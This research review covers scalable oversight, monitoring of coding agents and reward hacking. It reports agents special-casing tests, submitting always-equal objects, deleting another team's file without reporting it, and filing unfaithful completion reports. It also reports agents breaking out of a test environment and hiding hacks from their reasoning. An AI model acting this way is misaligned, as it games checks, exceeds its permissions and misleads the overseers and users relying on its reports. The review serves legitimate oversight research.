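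Sampling works only if the system can't adjust its answers to the questions it gets. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, which relies on an AI model being a program whose state the checker can save. The checker lets the model settle on all its claims, saves the model's state, and asks about one claim. It then restores the saved state and asks about another, so the model's answer can't depend on what else the checker has asked. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't rewind, as an agent with access to outside files might.

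They measured how much computation the method takes on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier guesses the digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The task is to find out whether most of its guesses, over many random six-pixel sets from one image, favor a proposed digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the checker consulted the classifier a median of only 74 to 80 times. With the most sets, checking took about an eighth as long as computing the result directly, while the system being checked took about 60 times as long.

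This is a very limited test of oversight. Guan and colleagues used at most 50 images, which they chose partly because the results were robust. For a simple majority vote, the checker could have estimated the result without the other system by sampling about as many guesses itself. The timings also exclude saving and restoring the system's state, although restoring a real model means copying its state.

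In the test, the checker verifies what most of the classifier's guesses are, not which digit is in the image. Robustness therefore protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a fake diamond that fools nearly everyone.

### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler form of debate. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and the same model in the role of critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the solver. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

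They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones:

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
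| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The gains in the first row and the two puzzle rows are statistically significant. In those three pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated success from failure. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no gain. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time under debate. With only five pairings, though, other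 differences in ability might explain the pattern.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving a judge an independent critique, but it provides little evidence about recursive debate, where the back-and-forth is supposed to narrow the dispute. The judges also had the concepts they needed, since a critic could point to an input that made a program fail or a grid that contradicted a proposed rule.

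*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as models improve. Fourteen models, the strongest a version of GPT-4o, played four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third chose the winner. The study then related each model's success to its general Elo rating, a score based on people's preferences between chatbots. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player is favored ten to one to win a direct contest.

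From these results they estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every link has to succeed, so three links that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of links, the estimated success rates were:

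| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Oversight success generally fell further as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate looks best, but Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who guesses at random also succeeds 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

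The exact percentages deserve little weight. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, and each set of debate questions had only 20 items. More encouragingly for debate, on three of the four sets, stronger judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But the questions had short answers in ordinary language, so the study did not test what happens when a judge lacks the concepts to understand the right answer.

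### Human judges and small checks

Both experiments used AI judges. People may find small checks easier than large ones, but they also make mistakes, and the mistakes add up. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff with the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts.

Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one of them. A random check finds the violation 1% of the time, so the organizer needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of catching it. If the organizer also wrongly sees a violation in 1% of checks, a flawless schedule passes all 300 checks only 5% of the time. Smaller checks help only if they reduce the error rate enough to offset the larger number of checks. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which each person judged one step of an argument. People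 could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

People also see only the steps the debaters show them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is right, debaters can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them.

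### Facts that the judge cannot state

Debate can close an abstraction gap when the judge would understand the missing fact. For example, an honest debater can tell the judge about the picture in front of the vault's camera and suggest looking from another angle.

A trick that relies on unfamiliar physics is harder to expose, because the honest debater would have to explain the physics in steps that the judge could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that a computation can be short when an AI system judges the steps but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. Recursive debate is meant to explore such a long argument without writing it all down, but obfuscated arguments also arise in this setting.

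Some knowledge may not break into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalizing from data. A system that has studied millions of medical scans might recognize a disease from a pattern that no doctor has described. A debater could not break that pattern into familiar signs, but could point to the system's record on earlier patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. The judge can check that record without understanding the pattern. This works only where people eventually learn the truth some other way.

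## How well do people and monitoring models track what an agent did?

An AI agent usually leaves a log of its actions, so an overseer could in principle check everything it did, but these logs are long. Sun and colleagues collected the histories of 100 real coding-agent sessions, which averaged about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), the length of a short novel. Many agents stop to ask for permission, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

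People therefore rely on shorter descriptions of the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that their shortcuts include treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Developers also treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and many read little more than its final report.

### What plans, tests and reports leave out

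A plan leaves out whatever the agent decides later. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. On average, agents left 28% of their planned steps undone.

Tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and a report that says only "passed" omits the conditions of the test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

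Final reports leave out the most. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, a typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions don't matter, but the amount omitted was almost no help in spotting trouble, since reports on work that developers later had to change omitted only 1.6 percentage points more. When agents departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than the log, so a report may match the plan even though the agent did something else.

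Agents' reports also contain some false claims. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the logs, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also found that, of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. *MCAIR* (2026), which presents a monitor that reads a model's internal values, treats a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the run, not as evidence of intentional deception.

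*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. The log is such evidence, but someone has to find the relevant part and understand it.

### AgentMonBench

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether AI models can do this for the user. The monitor, a model that reviews another agent's work, has to identify decisions the user should know about and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each:

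- **SpecGAP** tests for behavior that the requirements leave open. The researchers deleted four or five requirements from each task document, 484 in total, and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find what the code does that the document no longer specifies, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** uses swaps like the one in the quiz scorer, which the existing tests don't catch. Each program contains five swaps, and the monitor knows there are five.
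- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees everything up to the objection and has to name the decision the user should have confirmed. In one example, an agent's cleanup risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

AI models drafted much of this material, and people reviewed it. Two reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers in each part.

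The researchers also built a tool to help monitors, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program constructs it without using a language model:

1. It divides the material into small pieces of evidence, such as a line of code, a paragraph from the agent, or a command with its result. Each piece keeps a label showing where it came from.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviors. In code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result. In a session, it consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent replied.
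3. It groups behaviors by function or task and links the groups, for example when one function calls another.
4. It shows the monitor the parts that matter for the task. For code, these are the functions that match the task document, their immediate neighbors in the graph, and the matching passages of the document. For a session, it shows the whole history arranged by task.

For the quiz scorer, a monitor could then see the line that computes similarity next to the requirement for an exact match, but it would still have to detect that they conflict.

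The table gives scores without and with the graph for four of the eight models. All scores range from 0 to 1. A program calculated the three marked with an asterisk, and two AI judges gave the others.

| Measure | What it rewards | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: semantic F1 | Finding the deleted requirements without adding wrong ones | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.123 → 0.218 |
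| SpecGAP: question quality | Asking the user a question that would settle a requirement it found | 0.689 → 0.852 | 0.785 → 0.806 | 0.927 → 0.954 | 0.308 → 0.547 |
| SpecGAP: localization F1* | Citing the right code | 0.309 → 0.462 | 0.368 → 0.409 | 0.497 → 0.603 | 0.171 → 0.360 |
| SilentSwap: localization correctness | Locating all five swaps (half credit for three or four) | 0.413 → 0.540 | 0.188 → 0.258 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 0.185 → 0.230 |
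| SilentSwap: change correctness | Explaining all five swaps (half credit for four) | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.135 → 0.160 |
| SilentSwap: localization score* | Overlap between the cited lines and the changed lines | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.288 → 0.408 |
| FeedbackTrace: verification point alignment | Naming the decision the user should confirm | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
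| FeedbackTrace: evidence support | Citing evidence that proves what happened | 0.588 → 0.565 | 0.450 → 0.573 | 0.518 → 0.598 | 0.345 → 0.365 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate* | Citing at least one piece of the reference evidence | 0.540 → 0.580 | 0.480 → 0.600 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.340 → 0.370 |

Across all eight models, the graph raised 67 of the 72 scores. Some of the gains are tiny, and the two judges disagreed on whether the graph helped in 8 of the 48 comparisons they scored. The graph helped monitors most with finding evidence. On SilentSwap, it raised the overlap with the changed lines by 0.05 to 0.23, but the score for explaining the changes by less than 0.05. With the graph, Terra was slightly worse at naming the decision in FeedbackTrace, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly worse at finding deleted requirements. All eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they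 may be capable of more.

These scores come only from examples that contain something to find. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 examples that warranted an alert and 50 that didn't in each part. On real sessions, the graph raised GLM-5.3's detection rate from 46% to 54% and cut its false alarms from 36% to 16%. At the improved rates, if only one session in 20 contained a decision worth reporting, about 15% of GLM-5.3's alerts would be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 84% of the sessions that didn't need one, even with the graph.

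### People checking code

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes in short Python programs. Each of their 36 participants did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the provided checks in two, and had a silent defect in two. Participants could read the requirements and code, run their own examples, and question the agent.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average confidence (out of 5) |
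|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
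| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, but average confidence varied by no more than 0.7 points. A manager relying on these people's confidence would have had almost no warning about the class schedule.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the missing refunds, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not.

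A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain.

### Stepping in during a run

An overseer who watches an agent live must decide when to act without knowing how the run will end. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this in a simulated online shop where small AI models handled refunds, product recalls and stock. A program checked whether each task ended correctly.

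To score an intervention, they restored the shop to its state just before the chosen step, replaced the agent's action with the supervisor's, and let the agent continue on its own five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score is the difference:

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

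In one run, an agent sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. It succeeded five times out of five with a better email and once out of five with the original, so the correction scored 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five times with that change but succeeded three times out of five with the original refund, so that correction scored −60.

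Canale and Soulis tested models in two roles. In the after-the-fact role, the model saw a whole run, knew it had failed, and could change any step. In the live role, the model saw the run only up to the current step and could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible such as paying a refund. The live test used 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded.

| Model | Causal repair after the fact | Causal repair live | Interventions in failing runs | False alarms in successful runs |
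|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, so the differences between them come from when they acted and what they did. Sol was the only one of the four models tested in both roles whose live score differed significantly from its score after the fact. It intervened early, on average less than a third of the way through the run, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. An agent that reads the policy early still has to make the later decision itself, and it can make the same mistake again.

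A supervisor may have more than one good place to intervene. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, the supervisor could make it read the policy or correct the payment, and either counts toward the score if it works. The results cover honest mistakes in one simulated business, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. They support the claim that diagnosing a failure and preventing it can be different skills more strongly than the claim that any particular model is a good supervisor.

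### Missing evidence and misread evidence

An overseer can miss a problem because the evidence never reached them or because they misunderstood it. Sun and colleagues sorted the monitors' failures this way. These are the figures for Kimi K3, using the graph:

| Part | Failures | Never opened the right file | Opened it, but the relevant part was not shown | Saw the evidence and misjudged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
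| SpecGAP | 258 of 484 | 31 | 31 | 196 |
| SilentSwap (locating swaps) | 139 of 500 | 11 | 26 | 102 |
| FeedbackTrace | 57 of 100 | does not apply | 0 | 57 |

The result in the last row is partly due to the study's design, because monitors received the whole history and the researchers excluded sessions that depended on other information. In the other two parts, about three-quarters of the failures happened when the evidence was visible.

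The people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seem to show the opposite pattern, but the two studies count evidence differently. Of the 43 misses, 34 happened because participants never produced evidence that would expose the defect. In five they produced it and misread it, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. The participants had the faulty code on their screens the whole time, so by the standard applied to the monitors, all 43 would count as failures with the evidence in view. Still, having the code is not much help to someone who can't see what is wrong with it, and a well-chosen test can expose a subtle defect by producing an obviously wrong answer.

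To supply missing evidence, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking claims that have no such action. A reader would then see that "all tests pass" came from a session in which the agent never ran the tests. Supplying evidence can also help the agent. Some of the shop tasks depended on photographs or scanned labels, and in 17 of the 33 failures on those tasks the agent never opened one. Interventions scored an average of 50 points in those 17 runs and 28 in the runs where the agent had looked at an image and still failed. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

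Guidance can help an overseer who misreads evidence, while more evidence may not. Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and logs with two different sets of instructions. The model caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when given a procedure that took it through the common types of false claim. More time to reason helped some models, raising Claude Haiku 5.5's score for diagnosing failed runs from 32 to 47, but GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant gain. People also improved after they saw how their first three programs had done, going from resolving 28% of silent defects to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

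Some questions can't be answered from the log because they depend on what the user wants. Sun and colleagues built their graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it once on each of five tasks. In one, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, and the plan did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. With the review, the agent asked the user before choosing. Without it, the agent chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%, and explained its assumption only afterward.

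## What happens when training rewards cannot tell behaviors apart?

A training reward reduces everything an agent did in a run to a single number. If two very different runs receive the same number, training reinforces both equally.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and earns a point if the program then passes a set of tests. The agent could repair the faulty function, or it could add code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which programmers call special-casing. Both programs earn the point, but the second still has the bug. The people who rated the robot hand misread its behavior, but this problem can occur without anyone misreading the agent's behavior, because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

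Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high proxy reward but does badly by the designers' real standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives some older examples. In a racing game, a boat went in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. An evolved circuit that needed an oscillator instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

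### Rewards as compression

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a single explanation for such cases, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They write the score as

$$e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)$$

Here *x* is the task, *y* is what the agent produces, and *z* is all the features that determine how good the result is, such as whether it is true and safe. The compression operator *C* turns these features into a single score *e*. Results with the same score form an equivalence class, and the score provides no training signal that favors one member of a class over another.

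Like the observation function in a circuit check, *C* keeps some behavior and drops the rest. But engineers write down their observation function, while nobody can list everything a reward model drops. What gets dropped also depends on the training method. Human feedback reduces many people's context-dependent judgments to one number. Feedback from an AI judge leaves out whatever that judge fails to detect. A program that checks only final answers gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same last line.

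According to the hypothesis, three forces produce reward hacking. The first is the compression itself. The second, optimization amplification, is the pressure of training, which pushes the agent toward results that score well for the wrong reasons. The third, co-adaptation, arises when developers update the evaluator and the agent together and the two settle on shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues also sort the resulting behavior into four levels:

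| Level | What the agent exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to accompany high scores | Longer or more flattering answers |
| Representation | The score's indifference to how the agent got its result | A guessed answer with made-up reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the model that gives the score | Hiding an error from an AI judge |
| Environment | The tests, tools or sensors behind the score | Rewriting the tests |

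It is well established that a single number can't record everything that matters about a long run, and experiments have shown agents' scores rising while their real performance falls. The rest is a way of organizing the evidence. Compression does harm only when the score ranks some worse behavior above a better one, although Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimizing under such bottlenecks. A reward that gives every behavior the same score discards all information about behavior, but an agent can't exploit it because nothing the agent does will raise the score. Co-adaptation can't be a general cause either, since a fixed test suite doesn't adapt. The table would be just as useful for sorting examples if more capable agents didn't move up the four levels, though Wang and colleagues expect that they will.

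### Four responses to a bug report

A small calculation shows how compression and training pressure interact. Suppose the coding agent has four possible responses to a bug report. The true value is what the user would assign with full knowledge:

| Response | True value | Score | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Special-casing the tests | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| Partial fix | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% |
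| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When developers train language models with RLHF, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If *q* stands for the original probabilities and *s* for the scores, the agent's new probabilities *p* should maximize

$$\sum_i p_i s_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the agent has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

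$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{s_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}}$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. A smaller β makes moving cheaper, so training pushes harder for a high score:

| | Before training | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 2% | 12% | 19% |
| Special-casing | 8% | 49% | 78% |
| Partial fix | 40% | 33% | 3% |
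| Nothing | 50% | 6% | 0.02% |
| **Average score** | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| **Average true value** | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The real fix and special-casing have the same score, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Special-casing starts out four times as likely as the real fix and remains so however strongly training optimizes the score. The average value of a top-scoring response is therefore only 0.2.

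Mild training helps, mostly by moving the agent from doing nothing to doing something. Stronger training moves it from partial fixes, which have a true value of 0.6, to top-scoring responses, which average 0.2. The agent's true value peaks at about 0.35, when β is about 0.4. Once β falls below about 0.16, the trained agent is worse than the untrained one. The score rises throughout, so developers who watched only the score would not see the decline.

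A coarser score can work better. Suppose the tests are so lenient that a partial fix also passes them all and scores 1. The score then distinguishes fewer behaviors, but the true value rises from 0.26 to 0.51 at β = 0.25 and 0.52 at β = 0.1. Special-casing no longer outranks the partial fix, so training no longer replaces it. The result depends on which behaviors share a score and how common each was before training.

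Real training rarely reaches the formula's exact optimum, and the four-to-one ratio could change if the agent finds one response easier to learn. Wang and colleagues expect this to favor the shortcut, because the shortcut usually takes less computation than the real task.

### When could a proxy never mislead?

Designers might hope for a proxy that is simpler than their real standard but never ranks behaviors the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues worked out when this is possible. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

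$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. They count as hackable if a reversal is possible, even if training would never find it.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another that the owner prefers. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, omitting details is safe when the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the reward includes.

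That result assumes the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide by tossing a coin. Under the reward for the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5, and always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. The owner values these two behaviors at 0.5 and 1, so the reward ranks them in the opposite order from the owner.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. The theorem covers every set of stationary policies that contains an open set. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, and an open set includes, along with each policy, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the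 policies in the set identically. The shorter version in the paper's abstract, that one of the two rewards must be constant, omits the case of identical rankings.

The bug report shows why. Under the lenient tests, a partial fix scores 1, the same as a guaranteed real fix. Its true value is 0.6, the same as a gamble with a 60% chance of a real fix and a 40% chance of nothing. A gamble with an 80% chance of a real fix has a true value of 0.8, so it is better than the partial fix, but it also scores 0.8, so the tests rank it lower. The same kind of reversal occurs whenever a behavior has the same value as one gamble under the proxy and a different gamble under the true values, because some gamble lies between the two. The proxy avoids every reversal only if each behavior matches the same gamble under both, and then both rank everything the same way.

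Restricting attention to policies within some small margin of the best score doesn't help, because these policies still contain an open set. The same is true of policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any reward, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition by adding that these visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, backwards or as equal, and none of these rankings is both useful and different from the true ranking.

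The same paper extends the analysis to world models, the learned simulators in which some agents plan. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that exploitability is also essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee avoiding it. However, it derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid serious ranking reversals.

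Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of rewards as hackable if a brilliant behavior scores badly, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though training would almost never find that behavior. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. The lenient tests, for example, are hackable, but training on them still doubles the true value. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, so developers have to find out by experiment how often it happens.

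### Evidence from training runs and current agents

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, produced the pattern in the four-response example with a real model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its solutions passed. The test program was incomplete and had three deliberate weaknesses. One of them let a solution pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. The researchers used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether the solutions worked.

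The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. In one example, the model sorted a list correctly at step 20. By step 40 it was submitting an object that equals anything, and in its reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. At step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The researchers built the weaknesses into the tests, so the experiment shows how hacking develops but not how often it happens in commercial training.

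Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often finished agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the headline figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes what counts. An agent might tamper with the scoring, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on its results:

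| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reward hacking is more common in some capable agents than in others, which counts against treating it as an inevitable result of compression. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also average 0.8%. The figures also don't show why an agent cheats. It may have been rewarded for similar shortcuts in training, or the instructions may not have made clear what was allowed.

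Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were less reassuring in July 2026. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks and, when asked afterwards, said that doing so was wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor counted the cases, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. The two sets of results are compatible, because the tasks were different and a model with a low cheating rate, such as one in a hundred runs, has still cheated. Security tasks may also give agents more opportunities to cheat. InternetUA describes an incident that same month in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company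 that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers can penalize a shortcut if they recognize it, but this can backfire. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning as well.

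Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

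A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a much larger one.

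In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, although the comparison involves only one pair of runs. In terms of the compression hypothesis, the penalty grouped silent hacks with honest work and put admitted hacks in a separate class, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to stop writing about the hack.

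### Rubrics and rewards for intermediate steps

Several remedies try to split up the classes. One is a rubric, which replaces a single overall judgment with a list of criteria, each with its own points. For the bug report, a rubric might add a criterion that the program must handle inputs outside the tests. Suppose this lowers the score for special-casing from 1 to 0.7 and changes nothing else. At β = 0.1, the true value is then 0.81 instead of 0.21. Only the real fix now gets the highest score, so stronger training helps instead of hurting. Even an imperfect criterion can make a large difference, as long as it separates the behaviors that matter and scores the better one higher.

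Criteria help judges find faults. In Yang and colleagues' study of agents' reports, a procedure that worked much like a rubric helped a model find false claims. But those agents had not trained against the procedure. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where agents learn to exploit the evaluator, for example by satisfying the criteria selectively.

Adding a criterion for every known trick can also push a model toward other tricks. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the weaknesses in their test program, the model switched to exploiting those that still earned reward. Similarly, a rubric that forbids special-casing might lead an agent to edit the tests, unless another criterion covers that.

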